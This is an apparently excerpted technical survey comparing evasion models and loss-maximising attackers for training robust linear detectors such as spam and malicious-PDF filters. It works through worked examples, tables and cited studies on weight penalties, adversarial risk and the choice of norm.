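Biggio and colleagues tested this attack on detectors of malicious PDF files, using 500 malicious and 500 benign files. The features were counts of keywords in the file's structure. The evader could only add keywords, because removing an embedded object can corrupt the file. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine. Changing the strength of the weight penalty made no difference, but this penalty did not match the attack. The limit on the evader's total additions was an L1 limit, which calls for an L∞ penalty, whereas a standard support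 vector machine penalises the L2 norm.

### The model of Li and Vorobeychik

Li and Vorobeychik put these versions into one formula. The evader solves

minimise β·r(f(x′)) + η·c(x′, x) over x′ with h(x′) ≤ 0

where c is the cost of the change and r is a function that never decreases as the score rises. The constants β and η set how much the evader cares about each. The condition h(x′) ≤ 0 can require, for instance, that the input passes. If the solution is a change that the evader would not accept, the evader keeps x. The evader knows the detector, including its scores.

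They work with two special cases. Setting β = 0, η = 1 and h = f and adding a budget B gives cost minimisation under a budget:

minimise c(x′, x) subject to f(x′) ≤ 0 and c(x′, x) ≤ B

If no input meets both conditions, the evader leaves x unchanged. This is Lowd and Meek's problem with a limit on adversarial cost. When B equals G, it is also the rule used by Dalvi and colleagues, except in how it handles ties.

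In the trade-off model, the evader has no fixed budget and solves

minimise min{0, f(x′)} + c(x′, x)

While the detector flags the input, min{0, f(x′)} is zero, so a lower score doesn't benefit the evader. Below the threshold, each unit the score drops offsets one unit of cost. Li and Vorobeychik require the cost to be strictly convex, so each further unit of movement adds more cost than the last.

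In the running example with w = 1 and b = 0, let the cost be (x′ − x)²/8. The evader at +1 moves four units to −3, where the objective is −3 + 2 = −1. For the evader at +3, the best input that passes is −1, where the objective is −1 + 2 = 1. Staying put gives 0, which is lower, so this evader does not move. The table compares this rule with the others for the same detector.

| Evader's rule | Input at +1 | Input at +3 | Attacks missed | Hinge loss on malicious inputs |
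|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest change that passes, no limit | moves to 0 | moves to 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Cheapest change that passes, budget 1.5 | moves to 0 | stays | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest score, budget 1.5 | moves to −0.5 | moves to 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Trade-off, cost (x′ − x)²/8 | moves to −3 | stays | 1 | 4 |

The trade-off objective is not convex, so Li and Vorobeychik minimise f(x′) + c(x′, x) instead, and keep the original input if the detector would still flag the solution. They say this always gives either the best evasion or, when no evasion is worth its cost, the original input. The input at +3 is a counterexample, because the substitute objective moves it to −1, which passes, although the evader does better by staying. The substitute counts the drop in score from 3 to 0 as a gain, but that drop has no value in the trade-off objective. A designer can correct this by also checking that the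 final total is below zero.

The trade-off model also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling both w and b changes none of the detector's decisions, so an evader who only wants to pass while moving as little as possible behaves as before. In the trade-off model, however, it doubles the reward for each unit of movement. The evader at +1 now moves to −7, and the evader at +3, who used to stay, moves to −5. A weight penalty therefore discourages evasion in the trade-off model by shrinking the scores. It has no such effect on the evader who moves as little as possible unless it also changes which inputs the detector flags.

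Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) used the trade-off model in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* and reported that their results were not particularly sensitive to the choice of model. They tested a defence that retrains the detector on simulated evasions, so the finding does not directly carry over to weight penalties.

### Malicious training inputs as preferred actions

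All of these models measure the cost of a change from a starting point x. Li and Vorobeychik take x from the training data. They treat each malicious training input as what its sender would choose to send if the detector did not flag it, an idea economists call revealed preference. Each malicious input represents a separate adversary, whose behaviour depends only on that input and the detector.

This reading works best if nobody was trying to evade a detector when the designer collected the data. Dalvi and colleagues state a similar assumption, that the adversary has not tampered with the training set. Data from a filter that has been running for years may not meet it. Suppose spammers misspelt a word to get past the old filter. The model treats the misspelling as the version they prefer and counts a return to the normal spelling as a loss, though they would probably like to return to it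 anyway. If a new filter learns to flag the misspelling, the model overestimates how reluctant spammers would be to evade it by spelling the word normally.

The cost function is a separate problem, because the distance between two lists of features may be a poor measure of the work or lost sales involved in changing a real message.

### Adversarial risk

Let O(w, x) be the input that the evader sends in response to a detector with weights w, when the preferred input is x. Li and Vorobeychik define the adversarial risk as the detector's training objective after every evader has responded:

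Σ over benign i of loss(f(xᵢ), −1) + Σ over malicious i of loss(f(O(w, xᵢ)), +1) + λ‖w‖

The penalised risk, split in the same way, is

Σ over benign i of loss(f(xᵢ), −1) + Σ over malicious i of loss(f(xᵢ), +1) + λ‖w‖

The benign terms are identical, because people who send legitimate mail do not adapt to the filter. In the robust problem behind the weight penalty, by contrast, the attacker can also push benign inputs over the threshold. Biggio and Roli distinguish attacks on integrity, which get malicious inputs through while the system runs normally, from attacks on availability, which disrupt the service for legitimate users. An evader attacks only integrity, while the loss-maximising attacker chooses whichever attack adds more loss.

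The malicious terms differ because the adversarial risk evaluates the loss at the evader's response. Both formulas include a penalty, which represents the whole attack in the theorem of Xu and colleagues. In the adversarial risk, the response O already accounts for the attack, so the penalty serves its usual purpose of limiting overfitting.

The table gives the hinge-loss version of each part for the detector with w = 1 and b = 0. The evaders minimise cost with a budget of 1.5, and the loss-maximising attacker may move each input by 1.5.

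| Part of the objective | Penalised risk | Adversarial risk | Worst-case loss, individual budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign inputs | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Malicious inputs | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Penalty | λ | λ | none |

The adversarial risk can jump because the evader's response depends on the detector. Suppose the designer keeps w = 1 and gradually lowers the threshold from 0. The evader at +1 moves down with it and causes a hinge loss of 1. When the threshold reaches −0.5, the evader is at the limit of the budget, and the benign input at −1 has a loss of 0.5. If the threshold goes any lower, the evader gives up and returns to +1, where the loss is 0, so the total loss drops from 1.5 to about 0.5. The penalised risk is convex and never jumps.

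Choosing the detector under these conditions is a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a detector first and the evaders respond to what they see. Minimising the adversarial risk is much harder than ordinary penalised training and requires specialised algorithms.

### Inputs that already pass or cannot pass

If the threshold is at 2, the malicious input at +1 already passes, with a score of −1. A cost-minimising evader leaves it unchanged, so its hinge loss stays at 2. A loss-maximising attacker with an individual budget of 1.5 moves it to −0.5 and raises the loss to 3.5, although the detector already missed it. The attacker in the proof by Xu and colleagues can likewise use the whole pooled budget on an input that already passes.

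The models differ on this case. Dalvi and colleagues' evader stays where it is, but an evader who wants the lowest score uses the rest of the budget. The trade-off objective would also favour lowering the score further, so Li and Vorobeychik add a rule that inputs with negative scores do not move. As a result, an evader who starts just above the threshold may end up far below it, while one who starts just below it does not move.

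With the threshold back at 0, the input at +3 cannot pass on a budget of 2.5, so the cost-minimising evader sends it unchanged, with a hinge loss of 0. The loss-maximising attacker moves it to 0.5, which raises the loss to 0.5 even though the detector still flags it.

Sending the original makes sense if a detected attack can still have some value. A malicious app, for example, can earn money before the app store removes it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) gives the attacker a payoff of R(x) if the detector misses the attack and R(x) − D if it flags the attack, where R(x) is the reward from the attack and D is what the attacker loses by being detected. Under this payoff, an attacker certain to be caught should choose the attack with the largest reward, presumably the original. If a detected attack earns nothing, the attacker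 might as well send nothing, but the models above leave out that option.

### An evader who does not know the threshold

If the evader is unsure where the threshold is, however, lowering the score further could help in both cases, because an input that seems to pass might not, and one that seems hopeless might have a small chance. This is the reasoning behind Biggio and colleagues' attack, and it is the best argument that evaders resemble loss maximisers.

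The resemblance is exact if the evader knows the weights but not the threshold, believes that a lower score always improves the chance of passing, and can make any change within a budget without any drawback. The evader then maximises the chance of passing by minimising the score, which also maximises the loss on that input. The individual-budget formula from the previous section is therefore correct for malicious inputs, but it overstates the threat from benign ones because nobody alters them.

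If changes have a cost, the evader stops sooner. Suppose an evader at +1, facing a detector with w = 1, believes that an input with score s passes with probability 1/(1 + e^(4s)). This is 50% at a score of 0 and 98% at −1. Passing is worth 4, and each unit of movement costs 1. The evader maximises

4/(1 + e^(4s)) − (1 − s)

and the best score is about −0.66, where the chance of passing is 93%. If passing is worth 40 instead, the best score is about −1.27. Making the attack ten times as valuable has not quite doubled the safety margin. A loss-maximising attacker would use the whole budget in either case, however large it was.

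The difference arises because the chance of passing cannot exceed 1. Once it is close to 1, lowering the score further gains the evader almost nothing, while the hinge loss on a missed attack keeps rising by one unit for each unit the score falls. The evader's uncertainty smooths the step in the zero-one loss but leaves the loss bounded. How far the evader overshoots depends on the degree of uncertainty and on the drawbacks of further changes.

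Evaders can reduce their uncertainty by testing the detector. In Lowd and Meek's experiments, over half of the disguises needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum. Finding a disguise for the naive Bayes filter took a median of 261,000 test messages with the full dictionary and 25,000 with a list of 1,000 common words. Lowd and Meek note that knowledge of the domain can reduce these numbers considerably. Biggio and colleagues gave an evader 100 files labelled by the target detector, which was enough to train a rough copy of it. Attacks designed on the copy were almost as successful as attacks designed with full knowledge of the detector.

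The designer can also create uncertainty on purpose. Dritsoula and colleagues find that in their game the defender must choose at random among several thresholds, which apply to the reward an attack would bring, not to the score of an ordinary linear detector. The attacker's best reply is to imitate only the patterns of normal behaviour that bring the most reward, because choosing the least suspicious pattern would give up too much of it.

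An evader may also be unsure of the weights, and then a lower estimated score is not always safer. Biggio and colleagues point out that the estimate is unreliable where there are few training examples. They therefore tried a version of the attack that also pulls the input towards known benign examples, although this makes the estimated score fall more slowly. This version was less successful against linear detectors but more successful against neural networks and some kernel detectors.

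Retraining can change the weights too. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides play repeatedly, the evader padded spam with the words that counted most strongly towards legitimate mail, and after retraining those words no longer did. Adding more of them than necessary would have protected the spam against a small shift in the threshold, but not against this change in the words' weights.

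## When maximising loss and avoiding detection diverge

An attacker who maximises the training loss can cause exactly the same failures as an evader who only wants to pass. Whether this happens depends on which inputs move, how the attackers share the budget, how the loss treats scores below the threshold, and what happens to attackers who cannot pass. The derivations below are short calculations from the definitions of the two attackers, not published results, except where a paper is cited.

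### Where the two attackers cause the same misses

Take a linear detector with nonzero weights, a malicious input x that it flags, and an individual budget B. The loss-maximising attacker lowers the score as far as possible, by B‖w‖*, and the detector misses the attack if the result is zero or less. An evader who looks for the cheapest change that passes has to lower the score by f(x). The shortest movement that does this has length f(x)/‖w‖*, and the evader makes it if that length is at most B. In both cases the detector misses the attack exactly when

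f(x) ≤ B‖w‖*

An input with a score of zero or less also meets this condition, and the detector misses it even if no one moves it. With w = 1, b = 0 and B = 1.5, both attackers get every malicious input up to +1.5 past the detector, and none above +1.5.

Under zero-one loss, an attacker who maximises loss and one who only avoids detection do the same damage to every linear detector. If benign inputs stay where they are, the false alarms are also the same, so the worst-case loss and the adversarial risk are the same function of w and b, apart from any penalty against overfitting. The designer needs to know the attacker's budget and how to measure movement, but not whether the attacker stops at the threshold or goes further.

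A lemma in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2022) gives the same condition in a different setting, where people change their features to get the decision they want, such as approval for a loan. Reversing the decision is worth 2 to each person, and the cost is the Euclidean distance moved, so nobody moves further than 2. For people who want the wrong decision, the lemma implies that the detector is still right after they respond exactly when y·f(x) − 2‖w‖ is positive, which is the condition above with B = 2.

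The formula relies on linearity, but maximising loss and avoiding detection can also agree when the detector is nonlinear. For any continuous score function, some input within the budget passes exactly when the lowest score within the budget is zero or less. The attacker still has to find that lowest score, which can be hard for a complicated detector. With more than two classes, maximising the training loss can miss an evasion that would have succeeded.

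### When benign inputs move as well

The attacker in the theorem of Xu and colleagues can move benign inputs over the threshold. This changes the best threshold even under zero-one loss. In the running example, the benign inputs are at −3 and −1 and the malicious ones are at +1 and +3. Suppose that every input can move by up to 1.5, in whichever direction causes an error:

| Threshold | Errors if all inputs move | Errors if only evaders move |
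|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 1 (false alarm at −1) | 0 |
| 0 | 2 (false alarm at −1, miss at +1) | 1 (miss at +1) |
| 0.75 | 1 (miss at +1) | 1 (miss at +1) |

If all inputs move, the thresholds at −0.75 and 0.75 are equally good, because the two classes are mirror images of each other. With real evaders, the malicious inputs will move down but the benign ones will not move up, so the designer should lower the threshold.

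When there are several features, an attacker who moves both classes can also lead the designer to discard useful information. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) analyse a zero-sum game in which the attacker can move every feature by up to ε. Each feature averages μ in one class and −μ in the other, and they call it non-robust if |μ| ≤ ε, because the attacker can then push both averages to zero or beyond. At any equilibrium, the detector gives non-robust features no weight.

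Now suppose that μ is positive for the malicious class and only malicious inputs move. The feature then averages −μ for benign inputs and μ − ε for malicious ones, so the malicious average stays higher as long as ε is less than 2μ. A feature with μ between ε/2 and ε therefore gets no weight in the zero-sum game, though it could still help against evaders. For example, take the two inner inputs of the running example, at −1 and +1, with a budget of 1.5. If both can move, their total worst-case hinge loss is 2 + w for positive w, so the best weight is zero. If only the malicious one can move, the detector with w = 4 and b = 3 classifies both correctly, since the evader can only get down to −0.5 and the threshold is −0.75. This detector relies on a bias term, which the detectors in the model of Balcan and colleagues don't have.

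Legitimate senders may also adapt, though in their own interest. The writer of a newsletter might remove a phrase that a spam filter dislikes. Levanon and Rosenfeld's framework includes this case, in which everyone wants the same decision. If everyone has a budget of B, the losses that follow from their formula are

- for malicious inputs: max(0, 1 − f(x) + B‖w‖*)
- for benign inputs: max(0, 1 + f(x) − B‖w‖*)

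The budget increases the loss on malicious inputs and reduces it on benign ones. Both expressions are the ordinary hinge loss for the score f(x) − B‖w‖*, so the designer can train a detector as if nobody would respond and then lower its threshold by B. In the running example, this gives w = 1 and b = 1.5, with the threshold at −1.5. The benign sender at −1 has to move by 0.5 to pass, while the spammer at +1 would have to move by 2.5, which is more than the budget allows. The detector makes no errors if everyone responds, but it raises a false alarm if the benign sender does not.

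### When all inputs share one budget

A weight penalty of strength c corresponds to a pooled budget of c. Evaders do not share a budget, because each one pays for changes to a separate message. The evader with input xᵢ, if able to pass, moves it by f(xᵢ)/‖w‖*, so the total movement is

T = Σ f(xᵢ)/‖w‖*, over the flagged malicious inputs with f(xᵢ) ≤ B‖w‖*

The penalised objective is at least as large as the hinge loss after any movement totalling at most c, so it is an upper bound on the damage from these evaders if c is at least T. For a given detector, T grows with the number of evaders who can pass, but a penalty of fixed strength allows for the same total movement however many there are.

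The pooled attacker can also be stronger than any single evader. Suppose the designer sets c = 3 to cover two evaders with budgets of 1.5 each. With w = 1 and b = 0, a pooled attacker can use the whole budget on the malicious input at +3 and lower its score to 0. Either evader alone could lower it only to 1.5, because one evader cannot use the other's budget. A pooled budget can therefore overstate the threat from one input, even though it can understate the threat from many.

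### When depth past the threshold counts

Suppose that only malicious inputs move and each has its own budget, so both attackers cause the same misses. The hinge loss can still differ, because a missed attack with score s adds 1 − s to the total. An evader who makes the smallest change needed stops at a score of exactly 0 and adds 1, while the loss-maximising attacker keeps lowering the score until the budget runs out. For w = 1, b = 0 and B = 1.5, the losses are as follows.

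| Malicious input at | Outcome for both attackers | Hinge loss, loss maximiser | Hinge loss, cheapest-change evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | missed | 3.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | missed | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | missed | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | missed | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | caught | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | caught | 0 | 0 |

For inputs that the evader can bring down to the threshold, the difference is B‖w‖* − f(x), which is the evader's unused budget multiplied by ‖w‖*. The difference is zero at f(x) = +1.5, where the evader needs the whole budget to reach the threshold.

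The extra loss can mislead the designer about the value of small weights. With the threshold still at 0, the malicious input at +1 has a worst-case hinge loss of 1 + 0.5w, so shrinking w from 1 to 0.1 reduces its loss from 1.5 to 1.05. The input's worst-case score is then less far below the threshold, but the evader can still pass by moving one unit, as before.

How far a score falls below the threshold does matter to some attackers. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) considers an attacker who wants the detector to misclassify a malicious sample "with the largest confidence". This attacker seeks the lowest score within a budget, and the worst-case hinge loss is exactly right for flagged inputs that can reach the threshold within that budget. The loss is too high for an evader who can see where the threshold is and has a reason to keep the changes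 small.

Levanon and Rosenfeld identified a different problem with computing the hinge loss after the cheapest-change evader responds. This evader stops at the boundary, so every input it moves has a margin of zero. The resulting loss often can't be used to work out how to improve the detector. In the earlier example of a falling threshold, the loss on the input at +1 stays at 1 until the evader gives up, so following the slope of the loss on this input doesn't move the threshold towards that point.

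*Max-Margin Adversarial Training*, a method for neural networks, also uses the smallest successful change, evaluating the loss at the "shortest successful perturbation" of each input instead of using a fixed budget. According to the paper, minimising the loss there can maximise the distance between the inputs and the decision boundary. In the linear example, this can work if the altered input stays fixed while the training algorithm adjusts the detector. At the point 0 the hinge loss is 1 − b, so raising b reduces the loss and moves the threshold away from the original input. The evader then responds to the new threshold, and the algorithm repeats the step.

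### When attackers who cannot pass still add to the loss

Li and Vorobeychik assume that an evader who cannot avoid detection sends the original input, but an attacker who maximises loss moves it anyway. In the table above, this move adds 0.5 to the hinge loss for the input at +2, although the detector still flags it.

Balcan and colleagues distinguish the same two kinds of attacker. Some earlier game models assumed an adversary who would attack only if it changed the prediction. In their own game, as in standard adversarial training, the adversary attacks whether or not the prediction changes. They consider a linear detector and an attacker who can move every feature by up to ε. They prove that if the hinge loss is positive after the worst-case movement, that movement is the attacker's only best choice. If the hinge loss is zero even then, every movement within the budget is equally good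 for the attacker, including none. An attacker who maximises loss therefore strictly prefers to move the input at +2, but gains nothing by moving the one at +3.

For attackers who cannot pass, the two objectives thus differ only in a band of scores from just above B‖w‖* up to 1 + B‖w‖*. Each input in this band has a worst-case hinge loss below 1, but the band can still affect training if it contains many inputs. A weight penalty can make the effect worse because the band is always one unit of score wide, which is a distance of 1/‖w‖* in feature space, and this distance grows as the weights shrink.

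### The four points under attack

These differences all affect which detector training produces. In the running example, suppose each evader can move by up to 1.5 and makes the smallest change that avoids detection. The table compares detectors trained with different objectives.

| Training objective | w | b | Threshold | Evaders who pass | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss + λ\|w\|, λ between 0 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 2 | 0 |
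| Hinge loss + λ\|w\|, λ between 2 and 8 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 2 | 0 |
| Worst-case hinge loss, all inputs move by up to 1.5 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 2 | 0 |
| Worst-case hinge loss, only malicious inputs move by up to 1.5 | 4 | 3 | −0.75 | 0 of 2 | 0 |

The penalised detectors are those found earlier. The evader at +1 moves to 0 and passes, while the one at +3 would have to move by 3 to pass. Changing the penalty strength λ between 0 and 8 makes no difference, because the threshold stays at 0 throughout that range.

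If every input can move, the symmetry of the data again allows b = 0. For w ≥ 0 the worst-case total is

2·max(0, 1 + 0.5w) + 2·max(0, 1 − 1.5w)

where the first term comes from the two inner inputs and the second from the outer two. The total falls until w = 2/3 and rises after that. Using individual budgets in place of a pooled one has therefore changed the weight but not the threshold, and the same evader still passes.

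If only the malicious inputs can move, the designer can treat them as being at −0.5 and +1.5. The nearest benign input is at −1, so the gap between the classes shrinks from 2 to 0.5. Zero hinge loss requires −0.5w + b ≥ 1 for the nearest malicious input and −w + b ≤ −1 for the nearest benign one. Together these give w ≥ 4, and the smallest solution is w = 4 and b = 3. The evader at +1 would have to move 1.75 to reach the threshold at −0.75, which is more than the budget allows.

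More generally, for any budget B below 2, the smallest solution has w = 2/(2 − B) and a threshold of −B/2, so the weight grows with the evader's budget. According to the theorem, strengthening an ordinary weight penalty prepares for a larger attack, but doing so reduces w.

Ordinary training without a penalty could have produced the better detector by chance. With w = 4 and b = 3, the original inputs get scores of −9, −1, 7 and 15, so the hinge loss on the unaltered data is zero. The detector with w = 10 and b = 9 also has zero loss, and its threshold at −0.9 is also beyond the reach of the evader at +1. Any positive penalty rules out both, because w = 1 and b = 0 also gives zero loss with a smaller weight. Preferring the smaller weight is sensible against random variation, since a threshold at −0.75 or −0.9 is close to a benign input, but it is the wrong choice against evaders.

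A large weight alone does not prevent evasion. The detector with w = 4 and b = 0 has its threshold at 0 and misses the same attack as the penalised detectors. A weight penalty can also allow the right threshold if the training objective already includes the right attack. Adding λ|w| to the malicious-only objective, with λ between 0.5 and 5, gives w = 4/9 and b = 1/3, so the threshold remains at −0.75 and neither evader can pass. The penalty failed in the first two rows of the table because the training objective used it instead of modelling the attack.

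### Too pessimistic or too optimistic

A training objective can be too pessimistic about evaders, so the designer gives up accuracy to prevent harm that no evader would cause. It can also be too optimistic, so its guarantee covers less movement than evaders will make. The two errors need different corrections, and in the running example a larger penalty helps with neither.

A simple case of pessimism involves attackers who cannot pass. Suppose there is a second spammer at +1, and the designer keeps w = 1 and can choose only the threshold. Only malicious inputs can move, each by up to 1.5. As the threshold falls from 0 towards −0.5, both spammers can still pass. A threshold just below −0.5 would be a good choice, because neither spammer can pass and the benign input at −1 is still classified correctly.

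However, the worst-case hinge loss keeps falling. With b between 0 and 1.5, each spammer at +1 adds 1.5 − b and the benign input at −1 adds b, so the total is 3 − b. The minimum is at b = 1.5, where the threshold is −1.5. Lowering the threshold from −0.5 to −1.5 does not affect the spammers, who have already given up, but it makes the detector flag the benign input.

If the designer can also choose w, the problem disappears, because w = 4 and b = 3 again gives zero loss. It returns if a weight penalty keeps w small. With the second spammer included, adding λ|w| to the loss for any λ between 0.5 and 3 gives w = 0.8 and b = 1.4. The threshold is now at −1.75, so the benign input at −1 is again a false alarm, although the penalty left the threshold in the right place when there were only four inputs.

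Assuming the worst about benign inputs can make the detector useless. If the designer assumes all four original inputs can move by up to 2.5, the worst-case hinge loss is lowest at w = 0, where every input gets the same score. Against real evaders with the same budget, a threshold at −1 would still catch the attack at +3 and raise no false alarms.

The penalised objective is too optimistic if we replace each of the four inputs with 100 copies and set the penalty strength to 1.5, the budget of a single evader. Training still gives w = 1 and b = 0, with a penalised objective of 1.5. If all evaders share one budget, as in the theorem, that value allows at most one mistake. But if each evader has its own budget, the 100 evaders at +1 can each move by one unit and pass, which brings the hinge loss to 100.

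The designer might respond by raising the penalty to 100, which matches the evaders' total movement. The penalised objective is then also 100, so it is a valid upper bound on the loss. But training still gives w = 1 and b = 0, because the weight does not change until the penalty exceeds 200. The detector is therefore unchanged, and the same 100 evaders pass.

### Whether the worst case is too conservative

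Li and Vorobeychik review earlier work on detectors with binary features and call zero-sum models, in which the attacker maximises the defender's loss, "overly conservative". They consider the problem most serious when the loss is an upper bound on the zero-one loss, such as the hinge loss. Dritsoula and colleagues similarly describe the worst-case assumption behind some robust classifiers as "overly pessimistic in practice".

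*Adversaries with Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) makes a more recent version of the criticism. It shows that training against a loss-maximising attacker amounts to preparing for the worst of all possible preferences over the classifier's errors. For a detector with two classes, this includes attackers who gain from having legitimate inputs flagged. A designer who knows that nobody wants this can rule it out, which is the same as assuming that benign inputs stay unchanged.

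Ehrenberg and colleagues measured how much this caution reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained against loss-maximising attacks classified 79.8% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 93.1% for an ordinarily trained network. The network trained against attacks was 45.5% accurate under those attacks and averaged 69.9% against opponents who gained from only one particular wrong label for each class. These opponents were weaker than the attacker in training, so some of the caution was unnecessary. However, the 13.3-point gap on unaltered images is the accuracy lost when nobody attacks, and it does not measure how much a detector would lose by preparing for evaders.

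The main reply to this objection is that the worst-case loss still protects against evasion because it is an upper bound. For each malicious input with an individual budget, the worst-case hinge loss is at least as large as the hinge loss after the evader's response, which is at least 1 if the evader passes. If the total worst-case loss is below 1, no evader gets any of the training inputs past the detector, and there are no false alarms on the training data. This holds whether evaders stop at the threshold, go past it or give up. The designer may not know which they will do, so the extra caution can be worthwhile.

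Li and Vorobeychik also rely on an upper bound. Their retraining method repeatedly trains a detector, computes the evaders' responses to it and adds those responses to the training data. When no new responses appear, the training set contains every evader's response to the final detector, along with the original inputs and earlier responses. These additional inputs cannot reduce the total loss, so the total loss is at least as large as the adversarial risk. In experiments on the Enron email collection with 30 binary features, Li and colleagues found that this method did nearly as well as an algorithm that minimised the adversarial risk directly. A loose bound can therefore still lead to a good detector. Unlike the zero-sum bound, this one includes only changes that the model's evaders would make, and it leaves benign inputs unchanged.

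The extra depth in the hinge loss also has a use. To replace the flat loss at the evader's response, Levanon and Rosenfeld measure the margin from the original input and subtract the furthest distance a person would move. For people who want the wrong decision, the corrected loss is

max(0, 1 − y·f(x) + 2‖w‖)

This is the individual-budget formula with B = 2. They obtained it by modelling people who stop at the boundary, so the same loss can be used to train against both kinds of attacker. In their easier synthetic tests, the flat and corrected losses reached similar accuracy with all the training data, but the corrected loss needed fewer examples. In a harder setting, training with the flat loss did not reach the best accuracy even on the training data. Part of the apparent pessimism is therefore a margin that helps the detector with new inputs and gives the training algorithm a slope to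 follow.

The reply is much weaker when the bound is large. Compare two detectors from the running example, again with budgets of 1.5:

| Detector | Worst-case hinge loss, all inputs move | Hinge loss after evaders respond | Errors after evaders respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 2/3, b = 0 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1 |
| w = 4, b = 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The worst-case loss is a valid upper bound for both detectors, but it ranks them in the wrong order, almost entirely because of the benign input at −1. Moving this input by 1.5 would make either detector raise a false alarm. The detector with w = 4 and b = 3 would give it a score of 5 and a hinge loss of 6, while the detector with w = 2/3 and b = 0 would have a hinge loss of only 1.33. A designer who minimises the bound therefore chooses the second detector and accepts a real miss to reduce the loss from a false alarm that never occurs.

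The charge of conservatism is therefore most convincing for benign inputs. If the designer lets only malicious inputs move and gives each its own budget, the remaining pessimism comes from the hinge loss, and the charge is easier to answer. The charge does not fit the standard weight penalty very well, because a pooled budget can make the penalised objective too optimistic. Xu and colleagues chose a pooled budget to avoid the pessimism of individual ones.

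Some experimental evidence suggests that the difference matters. Li and Vorobeychik compared detectors trained on the adversarial risk with a support vector machine that used an L∞ penalty, which matches their L1 measure of cost. The detectors trained on the adversarial risk did significantly better against evaders with a limited budget. However, the two methods differ in how they treat benign inputs, the sharing of the budget and attackers who cannot pass, so the comparison does not show which difference was responsible. The features were also binary, which rules out the small continuous movements that the theorem assumes.

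### Conditions for agreement

The table lists the conditions under which a loss-maximising attacker is a good model of an evader, and the likely error when each condition fails.

| Condition | What happens when it fails | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Only malicious inputs move | The attacker also pushes benign inputs over the threshold | Too pessimistic about false alarms, which can keep the threshold too high and let attacks through |
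| Each input has its own budget | All inputs share a pooled budget | Too optimistic about many evaders at once, but possibly too pessimistic about one input |
| Depth past the threshold adds no loss, or the evader wants the lowest score | The loss keeps rising after the input has passed | Too pessimistic, with credit for smaller weights that stop nobody |
| Attackers who cannot pass add no extra loss | Movement that leaves an input flagged adds up to 1 to the hinge loss | Too pessimistic, with possible false alarms |
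| Both attackers have the same budget and measure movement in the same way | The assumed movements differ from those the evader can afford | Either, depending on which changes are cheap for the evader |

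## Choosing the norm, the error weights and the threshold to fit the attack

In the four-point example, the penalised detectors fail against evaders because their threshold is halfway between the classes. A designer can move the threshold after training, and can also choose the norm of the penalty and how heavily to count errors on malicious inputs during training. With these adjustments, a weight penalty can do much better against evaders than it did in the comparison so far.

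The adjustments also take little computation. Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016) observe in *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* that designers seldom adopt defences based on game theory or robust optimisation because these are complex, scale poorly and depend on theoretical conditions that are hard to meet. They looked for detectors that are harder to evade but take no more computation to train than ordinary ones.

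### Few large changes or many small ones

A sparse attack makes large changes to a few features, while a dense attack makes small changes to many. Russu (2017), in *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, measures sparse attacks with the L1 norm and dense attacks with the L2 norm. The matching penalties on the weights are therefore the L∞ norm for sparse attacks and the L2 norm for dense ones. An L∞ penalty depends only on the largest weight, so raising the smaller weights to that level does not increase it, and the penalty tends to produce even weights. Security researchers had already recommended even weights as a rule of thumb. The match between norms supports this advice for sparse attacks, but it can be wrong for dense ones, because extra weight on an uninformative feature gives the attacker another useful direction to move in.

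Suppose there are two features, with a benign input at (−2, −1) and a malicious one at (+2, +1). The classes are twice as far apart on the first feature as on the second. Training with the hinge loss and a weak penalty picks the smallest weights that give both inputs a margin of 1, with b = 0. The table shows how far the malicious input must move to reach the threshold.

| Penalty | Weights | Distance in L1 | Distance in L2 | Distance in L∞ |
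|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (1/3, 1/3) | 3 | 2.12 | 1.5 |
| L2 | (0.4, 0.2) | 2.5 | 2.24 | 1.67 |
| L1 | (0.5, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each penalty gives the longest distance to the decision boundary when distance is measured in its dual norm. The L1 penalty ignores the weaker feature. This works best against an attacker who can move every feature by the same amount and worst against one who changes a single feature.

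Russu's team tested the L2 and L∞ penalties on two tasks. One used 500 images of handwritten 8s as the legitimate class and 500 of handwritten 9s as the malicious class, and the other used 2,500 legitimate and 2,500 spam emails. The team trained on half of each set and tested on the other half. They chose the training parameters by cross-validation to balance detection without an attack against detection under simulated attacks, both at a false-alarm rate of 1%. They then attacked every malicious test input with increasing budgets and averaged the results over five repetitions.

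On the digits, the L∞ detector was much harder to evade than the L2 detector under sparse attacks, and the reverse was true under dense attacks. The size of a sparse attack was measured as the total change in the pixels' grey levels, and that of a dense attack as Euclidean distance. The spam test used only sparse attacks, which limited the number of words changed, and the L∞ penalty again did better.

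| Penalty | Score after sparse attack, budget 3,000 | Score after dense attack, budget 250 |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | −0.216 | 0.213 |
| L2, unequal error weights | −0.158 | 0.242 |
| L∞ | 0.112 | −0.163 |
| L∞, unequal error weights | 0.148 | −0.018 |

Only the signs are comparable between rows, because each detector has its own scale. The sparse attack evades both L2 detectors but neither L∞ detector, and the dense attack does the opposite, so the outcome for this image depended on the norm. But the parameters were also tuned on simulated attacks, so the experiment shows what a matched penalty can do when the designer already has a good model of the attack.

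### The cost in memory and speed

A detector with even weights has to store and compute every feature. This can be a problem on phones and embedded devices, so designers there prefer sparse detectors, which give many features a weight of exactly zero. An L1 penalty produces sparse detectors, but it leaves the remaining weights large, which exposes the detector to sparse attacks.

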